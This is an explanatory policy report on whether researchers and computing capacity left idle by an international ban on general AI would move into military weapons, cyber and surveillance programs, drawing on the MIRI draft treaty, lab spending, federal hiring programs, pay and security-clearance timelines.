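# Whether talent and computing idled by a ban on general AI would flow into defense programs

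## What would a ban on general AI leave idle?

A ban on general AI is a law or treaty that forbids companies and governments from building more capable general-purpose AI but lets them build AI for particular tasks. Researchers and campaigners who fear AI that humans could not control have proposed several versions. An effective ban would leave some researchers, engineers and data centers without their current work. Defense programs, meaning military and intelligence work on weapons, cyber operations and surveillance by the state or its contractors, are an obvious place for them to go.

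General AI means a single model that handles many kinds of task, like the models behind the chatbots of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which write software and answer questions on almost any subject. Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as recognizing vehicles in satellite images or finding flaws in software. Most proposed bans would stop general AI and permit narrow AI, usually with medicine or self-driving cars in mind. But much of what armed forces want from AI is also narrow, and few of the people drafting bans have specified whether the military may use the staff and machines that a ban would free up.

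How much talent and computing could move into defense programs depends first on how much a ban would idle, which varies widely with the ban's wording. Training creates or changes a model by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, using large amounts of data. Inference runs the finished model, such as when a chatbot answers a question. A ban on more capable AI would fall mainly on training.

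Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations the chips carry out. They usually measure the chips themselves against the H100, an Nvidia processor that performs about 990 trillion operations a second at the numerical precision common in AI work. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents has the capacity of 1,000 H100s, whichever company made its chips. The industry refers to all this capacity, including both chips and data centers, as "compute."

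### The MIRI draft agreement

The most detailed proposal for a ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers expect superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a full model treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead it, and other states would join later. They concede that the political will for the treaty does not exist, but it is still the best case to work through because it includes numbers.

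The heart of the draft is a set of limits on training runs:

| Training run | Rule under the MIRI draft agreement |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Free; no report and no approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report in advance, with code and data open to inspection; written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site; only techniques on an approved list |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |
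| Any run above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden, unless the treaty's technical body grants an exception |

Sixteen H100s, running efficiently, would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the 10^24 ceiling. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, from May 2026, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, beginning with GPT-4. Every frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable general models) would therefore have to stop the large initial training runs, known as pretraining, that produce its new models.

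Scher and colleagues would let existing models keep running. Labs could also keep adapting them to new customers' needs, using up to 10^22 FLOP freely and up to 10^23 with approval. They allowed this partly out of necessity. They counted between 50 and 100 models trained above the ceiling by mid-2025, and inspectors could not recall the many whose parameters anyone can download.

The exceptions matter for defense. The technical body may authorize runs of any size for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director deems safe, though the United States and China can each veto its decisions. Weapons are not on that list, but the article does not rule them out. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the If Anyone Builds It website for a 2025 book about superintelligence, has the same training limits and would idle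 about the same amount. Under that draft, a council of 15 states can grant exceptions by a two-thirds majority, which would make it harder for two large militaries to reach a quiet understanding.

Under separate rules for chips, states would have 120 days to bring every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared sites and hand over a register of the chips' location, type and quantity. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university lab. Large data centers would stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

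Inspectors would then check what the chips are doing, with lighter procedures for sensitive military sites. One method is to restrict a site to slow cabling between chips. Training by the methods of 2025 needs much faster links than inference does, so the site could still serve finished models but could not train large new ones. The operator would have to switch the hardware off only where inspectors could not get enough assurance about its use. The draft would therefore shut down very few machines, but it would ban their most important use and leave the owners to find another.

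Factories may also continue making new chips under monitoring, although the two leading governments could cap annual output to prevent stockpiling.

A limit on FLOP alone would go stale. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the operations needed for a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year. Three years of that, and a run at the 10^24 ceiling would match one that used to take 27 times as much. So the draft restricts research too, in four areas:

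- better methods for training general-purpose systems
- methods for training across scattered sites, or for slipping under the thresholds
- advances in making AI chips
- the design of faster or more efficient AI chips

The technical body would sort this work into "controlled" research, which may continue under monitoring, and "banned" research, which nobody may conduct, fund, host, teach or publish. Research on particular applications would stay legal, and the draft encourages it. Scher and colleagues name drug discovery, materials science, climate modeling and robotics for specific tasks. On a plain reading, a drone guidance system could count as robotics for a specific task.

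### Who would lose their work

A ban on general AI would first idle pretraining researchers and the people who invent general methods: new model architectures, optimizers (the procedures that adjust a model's parameters) and algorithms for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. Specialists in training models across many sites would lose their entire field.

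A ban would also idle many AI chip designers, who rarely figure in discussions of it. Chip production would continue, so factory technicians would keep working, but engineers designing faster processors would have to stop. Scher and colleagues counted 896,000 employees, in all roles, across ten hardware companies including TSMC, Samsung, Nvidia and Huawei, but they suppose that the crucial researchers may number only a few thousand.

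The ban would affect many people at the labs much less. The labs would still need staff to keep existing models running for customers, filter out misuse, sell subscriptions and build products on top of the models. Safety researchers would probably be busier than before, because Scher and colleagues suggest a strong record in alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) as one condition for lifting the ban.

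It is harder to tell whether the ban would idle engineers who make inference cheaper. The commentary on the research article includes advances in inference algorithms in the work that has to stop, but the draft's definition of frontier methods excludes techniques, such as prompting, that do not alter a model's parameters. A performance engineer's work might be banned or allowed, depending on how the technical body rules.

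For the number of people, Scher and colleagues offer about 5,000 researchers at the top AI companies. The basis is simple. They counted the contributors named in the announcements or technical reports of six models:

| Model | Developer | Named contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | Google | 1,135 |
| Llama 3 | Meta | 559 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 470 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 199 |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 177 |
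| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 168 |

The total is 2,708. Anthropic and xAI do not publish comparable lists, and other companies may have capable teams, so the estimate was rounded up to about 5,000.

This figure is rough. It probably includes many people whose work a ban would spare, because lists of this kind tend to credit those who worked on data, testing, safety and serving. But the lists date from 2025 or earlier, so they also miss people the labs have hired since. A ban would probably end the present work of a few thousand people worldwide. They would not all be available to one government, because 544 of the named contributors, a fifth of the total, worked on the three Chinese models.

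David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, gave a much smaller number in a 2025 interview, saying he would trust fewer than 150 people with "a giant dollar amount of compute" to develop a frontier model. He was describing how scarce a certain kind of judgment is, not counting the people a ban would put out of work. Scher and colleagues report a common belief that the group critical to frontier development numbers in the hundreds. A defense ministry would get very different results from hiring 100 of Luan's 150 than from hiring 100 people from the middle of the 5,000.

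Roughly 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, a wider group than the companies' researchers. Many of them work on applications and could continue. Academics who study general training methods would lose their topic, since the research restrictions apply however little compute the work needs. They would probably keep their salaries, because university researchers can change subjects without leaving their jobs. Pretraining specialists at a company would depend on their employer to find other work for the team.

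### How much of the computing would come free

Labs use their chips for more than training, so a training ban would free only some of them. The best recent evidence comes from Anthropic's filing to go public. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and an estimated less than a third on serving customers. Anthropic therefore spent about $6 billion or more on compute for uses other than serving customers in those six months.

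Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Epoch's Josh You, finds that OpenAI's spending is growing a little more slowly, tripling each year. At these rates, the date of a ban matters almost as much as its terms, because a ban a year later would affect a research budget several times larger.

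The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants labs to disclose their compute use to auditors, gives a finer breakdown in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). The paper includes a sample disclosure, with figures made up to illustrate the form, in which 64% of a lab's compute goes to capabilities research, 19% to serving customers, 4% to safety filters and 4% to other research, while 7% sits idle. These figures fit what Anthropic told investors.

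If the 64% figure is about right, a rule against very large runs alone would free less than that, because capabilities research includes many small experiments as well as the big run that produces a new model. If the ban also included the MIRI draft's limits on research, most of the 64% would lose its purpose. A reasonable guess is that a strict ban would idle half to two-thirds of a frontier lab's compute, but the real data come from one company. Google, which also runs AI inside search and other products, may divide its chips quite differently.

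These chips might not stand idle. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimated trends in the world's inference capacity and found that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, was growing much faster than supply. A lab barred from training could therefore use its chips to serve customers, who are already short of capacity. Larsen and Dean propose this shift as a policy in its own right. In their example of a slowed-down lab, research on capabilities falls from 64% to 19% and serving customers rises from 19% to 51%, while the idle share stays at 7%.

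Customers might not absorb all of the computing capacity. Part of the demand for AI surely rests on the expectation of better models next year, which a ban would rule out. Several labs would also be selling models of similar quality that they could no longer improve, which usually drives prices down. More chips are still to come. Downing reports that Anthropic's filing details $800 billion in chip contracts. A company with commitments on that scale and no new model to train would look hard for anyone who would pay to use the chips, including governments.

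The people and the machines would also become available at different times. The 120 days apply to declaring and consolidating chips. The articles on training and research have no such grace period, so a pretraining team could lose its project on the first day, while inspectors were still working through the hardware register. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence services to locate the largest data centers within days or weeks, and think moving the smaller clusters could take longer.

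### Looser bans and shorter ones

Other designs could idle almost no capacity. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants an international ban on superintelligence, by which its leaders mean AI able to outsmart and outcompete humanity. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour treat compute and current AI systems as "precursors" for states to regulate and monitor. By most accounts no lab has built a superintelligence, so no lab would have to switch anything off when the ban took effect. Pretraining would continue until some authority judged the next run too dangerous. Leahy and Alfour give no compute limit, but if that authority set one at 10^24 FLOP, the result would be much like the MIRI draft.

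They address the military more directly than most. They point out that precursors are already used in war, from Ukraine to the recent conflict between the United States and Iran, and see this as a reason not to give up precursors unilaterally. They would also consider sanctions against a state that puts general-purpose AI into its military command systems. That proposal doesn't cover specialized weapons software.

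The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter of October 2025, gives equally little detail. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can be done safely, along with strong public support. The letter contains no compute threshold or list of restricted research, so we can't tell from it who would lose their job.

Leahy and Alfour also object to a ban on new data centers in the United States. They argue that companies would put the same money and people into better algorithms, or would build abroad, for instance in the United Arab Emirates. If they are right, a construction ban would block future data centers there but idle hardly any researchers, because their current work on general AI would still be legal. A ban that covered research and applied in most countries would prevent both responses. That would make it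 more effective, but it would also push more people into whatever work remained lawful, including narrow defense work.

The length of a ban matters as much as its scope, and there is now a small example of a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues for slowing it down. He disclosed in the essay, published on November 30, that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says that the company would use the time mainly to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment, and that no incident prompted the decision.

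Very little seems to have gone idle when Anthropic delayed pretraining its next frontier model. The company moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to projects focused on alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Its current models stayed on sale, and research and development continued. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project modeled the delay and estimated that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which is probably a slight underestimate.

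One commenter under StanislavKrym's post guessed that Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would use the time and compute to refine them, as in any normal cycle. Even if that is wrong, a lab with more demand than it can serve has little reason to leave expensive chips idle for six weeks.

An employer who expects to start again in January keeps paying the team and finds it other useful work, because this costs little compared with rebuilding the team later. That changes when nobody knows the restart date. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, and no company will pay pretraining specialists to wait that long. The labs would begin to let people go at some point between six weeks and several years into a halt, and the best of them would probably leave earlier.

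## Is there defense work these people could do, and who else would hire them?

Some skills from a frontier lab would be much more useful to a military than others. A ban would hit pretraining researchers hardest, and they know how to run a single training job on tens of thousands of chips, which almost no weapon requires. Engineers who make models small, fast and cheap would fit into defense work much sooner, but a ban might leave many of them in their present jobs.

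*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) separates general systems that plan and reason from narrow applications such as image recognition and late-phase targeting, which guides a weapon on its final approach. The paper adds that the boundary is blurring as general systems take over specialized functions. It also concludes from the past decade of research that deep learning, given enough computing power and data, will solve any problem for which engineers can measure success. If so, a lab researcher's value to a defense program depends a good deal on how easily the program can tell a good result from a bad one. A computer can often do this in seconds in cyber work, while a weapons program may need a day at a test range.

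### Weapons

A common aim is a drone that can keep flying and find its target after jamming has cut off GPS and the operator's radio link. Engineers train a neural network on labeled images to recognize targets such as armored vehicles. Then they shrink it to fit a chip that draws a few watts, either by storing its parameters with fewer digits (quantization) or by training a small model to imitate a large one (distillation). The drone navigates by matching camera images to a stored map. Flying many drones together also requires software that divides the targets among them and adjusts when some crash or lose contact.

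Labs routinely quantize and distill models to cut the cost of serving customers, so their performance engineers could start on this work almost at once. So could computer-vision researchers. Reinforcement learning researchers know the mathematics for flight control and coordination, but many of them have spent recent years on models that write text and code. They would need some months to learn about aircraft, sensors, and why a controller that works perfectly in a simulator fails in real wind. A specialist in very large training runs would have to start again as a very good general machine learning engineer, since a target recognition model can train on a handful of chips.

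Better researchers would not remove the main delays in peacetime defense programs. The internet has very few labeled infrared images of another army's vehicles under camouflage nets, so the military has to collect its own. Someone then has to fit the chip, camera and software to an airframe and fly it at a range with a limited number of slots. Pentagon policy issued in 2023 also required senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Ukraine's developers move faster because they have footage from the front and can test against a live enemy.

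### Cyber operations

Cyber work is much closer to what the labs already do. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. To reduce the risks of a wide release, the company limited access to a few major technology companies under a program named Project Glasswing, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*. Although Mythos Preview is a general-purpose language model, it autonomously found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*.

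Britain's AI Security Institute also tested the model, and the clearest gains in its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, were on simulated attacks with many steps. On one simulated network, Cooling Tower, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had completed it.

Skeptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence on two skills, finding flaws and exploiting them. For exploitation, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and put Mythos about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Serious vulnerabilities recorded for 21 organizations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May,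 but Glasswing came with up to $100 million in usage credits, and earlier models might have found as many with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, received reports of one minor flaw and four false alarms.

Even on the skeptical reading, a lab had become one of the best in this field with a general model. The daily work at AI labs also overlaps with the work of developing cyber weapons. CyberGym, a benchmark in Epoch's index, contains 1,507 past flaws in real software. A model scores when its input crashes the flawed program but not the repaired version. Engineers who build reinforcement learning tasks routinely write automatic tests like this, and a cyber weapons unit could use these engineers from the first week. The labs' own security testers would fit in just as fast. Programmers who tune software for particular chips know how memory behaves, which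 exploit writers need to know, but they would have to learn to reverse-engineer software without its source code.

Much of Mythos Preview's hacking skill seems to come from being good at software in general, and a ban would forbid training a better general model. Under the MIRI draft, staff could adapt existing models within the limits on further training, and build tools around them. Whether a small specialist model could go further is uncertain. Epoch reports the startup AISLE's claim that some small open models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, but recognizing a known flaw is easier than finding a new one.

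An intelligence agency with plenty of hacking skill still needs a way into a particular network, legal authority to use it, and a realistic copy of the network for practice. Lab researchers would not bring any of these.

### Surveillance

Surveillance programs use software to make many kinds of records searchable for analysts. The software transcribes and translates intercepted speech, recognizes faces and vehicles in video, and converts documents and images into lists of numbers so that analysts can search for similar items. It then has to link the phones, cars and bank accounts that belong to the same person, a step called entity resolution, and place everything on a map and a timeline.

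Building a surveillance database involves some of the same work that AI labs do on a larger scale when they prepare training data. The people who filter and deduplicate trillions of words of web text for pretraining would be among the first idled by a ban, and they could start on such a database right away. So could engineers who work on search, speech or images. Both groups would have to learn about location data and the rules on whose records an agency may hold, but that would probably take weeks or months.

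AI companies already do some of this work without a ban. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), Anthropic's Claude was already in use on classified networks as part of Maven, a toolkit from the data-analysis company Palantir. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military uses of data, told Biddle that the contract terms have engineers working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing.

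Hiring more engineers would not fix the biggest problems here either. Agencies keep their data in separate systems that work poorly together, and the law often bars them from sharing it. Mistakes are also hard to catch, because nobody tells analysts when the software has matched the wrong person.

When Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior national security figures about military AI, many named adoption as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, compared the problem to sitting in front of a feast when your "jaw is wired shut." If Danzig is right, armed forces have more use for engineers who can work alongside a unit and get software working than for people who invent methods for training AI models.

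### Ways into defense work

The quickest way into defense work would be through people's current employers. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Biddle reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses including warfighting, intelligence and logistics. A lab with such a contract could reassign an idle team to it in days, although anyone handling classified material would need a clearance first.

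On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced a broader set of agreements to put companies' AI on its classified networks. It named Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and Reflection, a startup backed by Nvidia, and added Oracle a few hours later. The agreements cover Impact Level 6, for secret data, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies were already on contract while others were still settling the details. The Pentagon didn't disclose deployment dates or payments, so it is hard to tell from the agreements how many people the work will employ.

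Anthropic was missing from the list because of a dispute over safety restrictions on military use, according to Martin's *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (2026). The administration had tried to ban the company from government work, yet the National Security Agency was reportedly using its Mythos model. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said relying on any one partner would be irresponsible. A government that wants several suppliers has reason to keep several labs' defense teams in business, whatever happens to the labs' research. Not everyone on those teams would stay, since at least two Google DeepMind researchers have left over its military work, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

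These agreements are for deploying existing models, so they create work for engineers who install, adapt and support software, but much less for researchers who were designing new architectures.

Defense companies could also hire these people. Anduril makes drones and other autonomous weapons, and Palantir builds software that combines data from many sources. Both can offer stock, set their own salaries, and hire without following federal hiring rules. Neither is huge, though. Palantir had about 3,900 employees at the end of 2024, so a few hundred people from the labs would be a large intake.

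In June 2025 the Army also commissioned four senior technology executives, with backgrounds at companies including Meta, OpenAI and Palantir, as part-time lieutenant colonels in a reserve unit called Detachment 201. The unit gives the Army advice from people it could never afford to employ, but four part-time posts would not employ the thousands of engineers a ban could put out of work.

The main federal program is the US Tech Force, which the Trump administration launched in December 2025 to bring early-career technologists into government for two years. The Office of Personnel Management, or OPM, runs it with private partners including Anduril, Palantir, OpenAI and xAI. It aimed to hire 1,000 people, possibly by the end of March. Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026) reports that the program had made 180 to 200 hires by May, and that only 10 of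 them had started. About 60 were at work by June and about 500 by mid-November, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026).

That's about 90 people a month since June across all participating agencies. At this pace, hiring another 1,000 would take the government most of a year. The program is still large by past standards. LawAI's *US Tech Force* compares it with the Biden administration's AI Talent Surge, which hired around 250 people in a year, and the US Digital Corps, whose 2024 cohort had 70.

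In June 2026 the Pentagon and OPM added War Force, a version of Tech Force for the military alone. It seeks hundreds of engineers on top of Tech Force's 1,000. Some would work "all the way down to the unit level," according to a defense official quoted in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon seeks to hire ‘hundreds’ of software engineers for 2-year tours*. OPM asked for experience in deploying frontier AI, machine learning and data systems, which many people at the labs have. Most of the jobs are in Washington, D.C. (Defense One, 2026), while most of the American labs are in California. Applicants must also be US citizens who can get a Secret or Top Secret clearance, according to DefenseScoop's *Trump administration announces ‘War Force’ effort*.

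### Are there enough posts?

At least in cyber work, defense programs have many posts to fill, so a lack of openings does not explain these small numbers. Mark Gorak, a senior official in the Pentagon's technology office, said in November 2026 that the Pentagon's cyber workforce of about 240,000 was short 24,000 people (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training*). That shortage is nearly five times the number of researchers at the top AI companies, which is about 5,000.

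There is no general lack of applicants either. Federal News Network (2026) reported that 35,000 people had shown some interest in Tech Force by March, and just under 10,000 of them had applied for its 1,000 places. Much of the delay seems to come from the hiring process. The Energy Department's chief information officer complained of lengthy onboarding, and another federal official said that rules favoring veterans had made hiring for the program difficult. The administration had also pushed almost 20,000 technology workers out of government before it began recruiting new ones, which probably hurt its reputation as an employer.

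But a vacancy in the cyber workforce may not suit an AI researcher. The Pentagon sorts this workforce into 79 roles, and much of the work is probably routine network protection and maintenance. Lab engineers could learn it, though few would choose it. Getting hired would at least be easier than before, because the Pentagon is moving to tests of practical skill. "I don’t want your pedigree," Gorak said. Candidates will have to do the job's tasks on a simulated network, within a time limit and with help from AI.

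Defense jobs for researchers are scarcer. The government would have to create most of them by expanding its own laboratories or giving contractors more money. Congress can fund both, but that normally takes a budget cycle of a year or more, and by then the most sought-after researchers would have found other work.

### Pay before and after a ban

The federal government pays far less than the labs do now. *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) puts the average cost of an Anthropic employee at $107,000 a month, so the top Tech Force salary for a year would cover less than two months of that cost. At OpenAI, stock awards alone averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across roughly 4,000 employees, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited by Fortune (2026). Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives rough pay estimates for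 the rest of the field.

| Position | Approximate pay per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Postdoctoral AI researcher | $50,000 | Epoch AI |
| Tech Force engineer | $150,000 to $200,000 | Breaking Defense |
| War Force engineer | Up to nearly $200,000 | DefenseScoop |
| Typical frontier lab researcher | $1 million | Epoch AI |
| Average Anthropic employee (cost to the company) | $1.3 million | Kabir |
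| Average OpenAI employee (stock only, 2025) | $1.5 million | Fortune |
| Superstar researcher | Over $30 million | Epoch AI |

At Anthropic's average cost per employee, a $200 million contract would pay for about 155 people for a year, even if none of it went to computing. The four contracts of July 2025 would together pay for about 620. Defense budgets could cover many more, but a program manager would have to justify spending as much on one machine learning engineer as on six other employees.

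A ban would shrink the pay gap, though, perhaps drastically. Epoch AI attributes the highest salaries to a "superstar effect," which turns small differences in ability into large differences in pay. The effect arises when one person's work reaches a huge market and several less able people can't replace the best one. Frontier labs meet both conditions. A single improvement reaches close to a billion ChatGPT users. Because computing is scarce, a lab can run only a limited number of large experiments, so it will pay a great deal for someone who picks the right ones. Competition between labs and the trade secrets researchers know push pay up further.

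Labs pay star researchers mostly to pick large experiments, help win the race, and bring knowledge of secret methods. A strict ban would end the experiments and the race, and it would outlaw many of the methods. Salaries for pretraining researchers would then drop toward what other employers pay good engineers, which is still more than the government pays but not six times more. Comparisons with today's pay therefore overstate how hard it would be for defense companies to hire these people.

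Past earnings would reduce the pressure on some of these people to find new work. Someone with several million dollars in OpenAI stock can afford to take a year off or work for a charity. But the ban would presumably also lower the stock's value, so recent hires with large unsold holdings would feel more pressure to find work than colleagues who had already cashed out.

### Civilian employers

Civilian companies would compete hardest for the people weapons programs could use soonest. Self-driving cars and warehouse robots have to recognize objects in real time, using cameras, other sensors and an onboard computer. A performance engineer from a lab could do much the same work at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, as at the defense company Anduril, and could start at Waymo without waiting for a security clearance.

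The ban's terms might also favor civilian work. The MIRI draft's exceptions name self-driving vehicles and medical technology but not weapons, so a pretraining researcher who wanted to keep running very large computing jobs would find the clearest legal openings in those two fields. Drug discovery companies already use model designs related to those behind chatbots, for instance to predict the shapes of proteins, and a pretraining team working with biologists could be useful to them within months. Laboratory experiments and clinical trials would limit how many such teams the industry could employ.

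Trading firms can probably come closest to matching lab pay. They want people who can find faint patterns in noisy data and make hardware respond in microseconds. People have moved between the two fields before; DeepSeek, for example, grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer. Trading firms hire selectively, so they might take hundreds of people from the labs, but probably not thousands.

Universities can offer more freedom over research topics, though postdocs earn a twentieth of what AI lab researchers do and permanent posts open up slowly. Researchers who are already rich may not mind the lower pay.

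Foreign employers in countries that joined the ban could offer the same lawful work as American ones. Only a country that stayed out could offer pretraining researchers their old work back. That offer would reach many researchers at American labs who cannot apply for War Force because they are not US citizens.

The United States has well over a million software developers, so in normal times its companies could absorb the few thousand people idled at the labs within a year or so. But a ban might bring down AI companies' share prices and set off layoffs across the industry. People from the labs would then be competing with many others for work, and a steady defense job at $200,000 would look much more attractive.

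### Could existing models do the work instead?

Most proposed bans would leave today's general models running, and those models can already do much of an engineer's job. So a defense program with access to Mythos Preview might have less need for the people who built it.

The best evidence that these people could do defense work comes from cybersecurity. Palo Alto Networks, a security company cited by Epoch AI, tested frontier models including Mythos Preview and said they did the equivalent of a year's penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into a system) in under three weeks. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite security researchers, though the model found no entirely new classes of flaw. A defense ministry may not need a lab's cooperation to get such capabilities. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*,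 argues that restricting Mythos has lost much of its point because models that anyone can download are catching up. Uren interprets a joint warning from the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, to mean that the agencies no longer think it possible to keep such capabilities from malicious users.

Early users still needed people, however. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that results may depend less on fully autonomous hacking than on how well people direct the models, check their findings and use them. Mythos Preview reduces the time experts waste on false alarms, because it can often prove that a flaw is real by writing a working exploit for it. Each flaw then takes less labor, but an agency may respond by searching ten times as much code with the same staff.

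The effect would also depend on seniority. Tech Force recruits people early in their careers, and junior engineers do much of the work that models now do well. Epoch AI expects researchers with deep intuition and years of management experience to gain most as research turns into directing many copies of a model. A defense program could therefore be eager to hire a few dozen senior people from the labs but have little use for several hundred junior ones.

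Models can write flight software and label images for weapons programs, but they can't shorten the wait for a test range. Surveillance programs would mostly use the models to do the surveillance itself, and would need engineers to connect them to each agency's records.

A long ban might eventually make human experts more valuable. The models would stay about as capable as they were when the ban began, while software companies kept using them to find and fix flaws in their own code. After some years, widely used software would contain few flaws that those models could find. Curl may already be close to that point, since its maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners before Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in it. Agencies trying to break into such software would need people who could find what the models had missed.

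## Who could get a security clearance, and how long would it take?

Many of the defense jobs that would suit people from the labs involve classified information and so require a security clearance. The United States has two main levels, Secret and Top Secret. Some drone work needs only a Secret clearance or none, but work on offensive cyber operations or intercepting communications usually needs Top Secret. So engineers who already build hacking tests for models would probably wait longest for access, even though they are the ones a defense program could use soonest.

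### How a clearance works

To get an American security clearance, a person needs a federal agency or contractor to sponsor them for a particular job, so a researcher who lost work because of a ban would first need an employer. A contractor can start the paperwork once the candidate has accepted an offer in writing.

The contractor itself also needs a clearance, called a facility clearance. Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance took 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Established defense contractors already have a facility clearance, but a startup founded by former lab researchers would not, and it might run out of money while it waited.

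Applicants then fill in a long form about their homes, jobs, relatives, foreign travel and foreign contacts. Investigators check this against records and, for Top Secret, interview the applicant and people who know them. *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026) reports that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does 95% of the government's background investigations, about 2 million a year of all kinds. The CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) can do some or all of their own. The CIA and the NSA also usually require a polygraph test, so published averages may understate the wait for the most secret cyber and surveillance jobs.

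In the last step, adjudication, officials weigh the file against a list of 13 concerns, including debt, drug use, criminal conduct and foreign influence. An AI researcher with a spotless record would still have to explain parents in Shanghai, a former adviser in Moscow or a dozen foreign coauthors. Cannabis use can count against an applicant even though it is legal under California law.

### Waiting times

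Published waiting times vary widely, mostly because they measure different things. The most relevant figures are for contractors' employees, since contractors would probably do much of the hiring. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, reports that a first Top Secret clearance for these employees took an average of 243 days in 2026: 20 to open the case, 97 for the investigation and 126 for adjudication. These averages cover all cases, including the slowest.

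The government's own figures look much better. The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform, reports in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* that investigations for high-risk posts, including Top Secret ones, fell from 157 days to 60. The 60-day figure excludes the slowest tenth of cases and all time spent on adjudication. For the same quarter, April to June 2026, the council's main *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* gives 67 days on the same basis and 82 days with the slowest cases included.

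| What the figure measures | Days | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Top Secret for contractors' staff, whole process, all cases | 243 | ClearanceJobs |
| Secret for contractors' staff, whole process, all cases | 197 | ClearanceJobs |
| High-risk posts across government, whole process, fastest 90% (January to March) | 148 | Performance Accountability Council, main report |
| High-risk posts, investigation only, all cases | 82 | Performance Accountability Council, main report |
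| High-risk posts, investigation only, fastest 90% | 60 or 67 | Performance Accountability Council, supplement and main report |
| High-risk posts, preliminary decision to let someone start | 24 | Performance Accountability Council, main report |

None of these numbers is very certain. GAO, Congress's auditor, has found the government's data on clearance times too unreliable for proper oversight. Czyz reports that average times for first Top Secret clearances rose from 2022 to 2025, so the improvement is recent.

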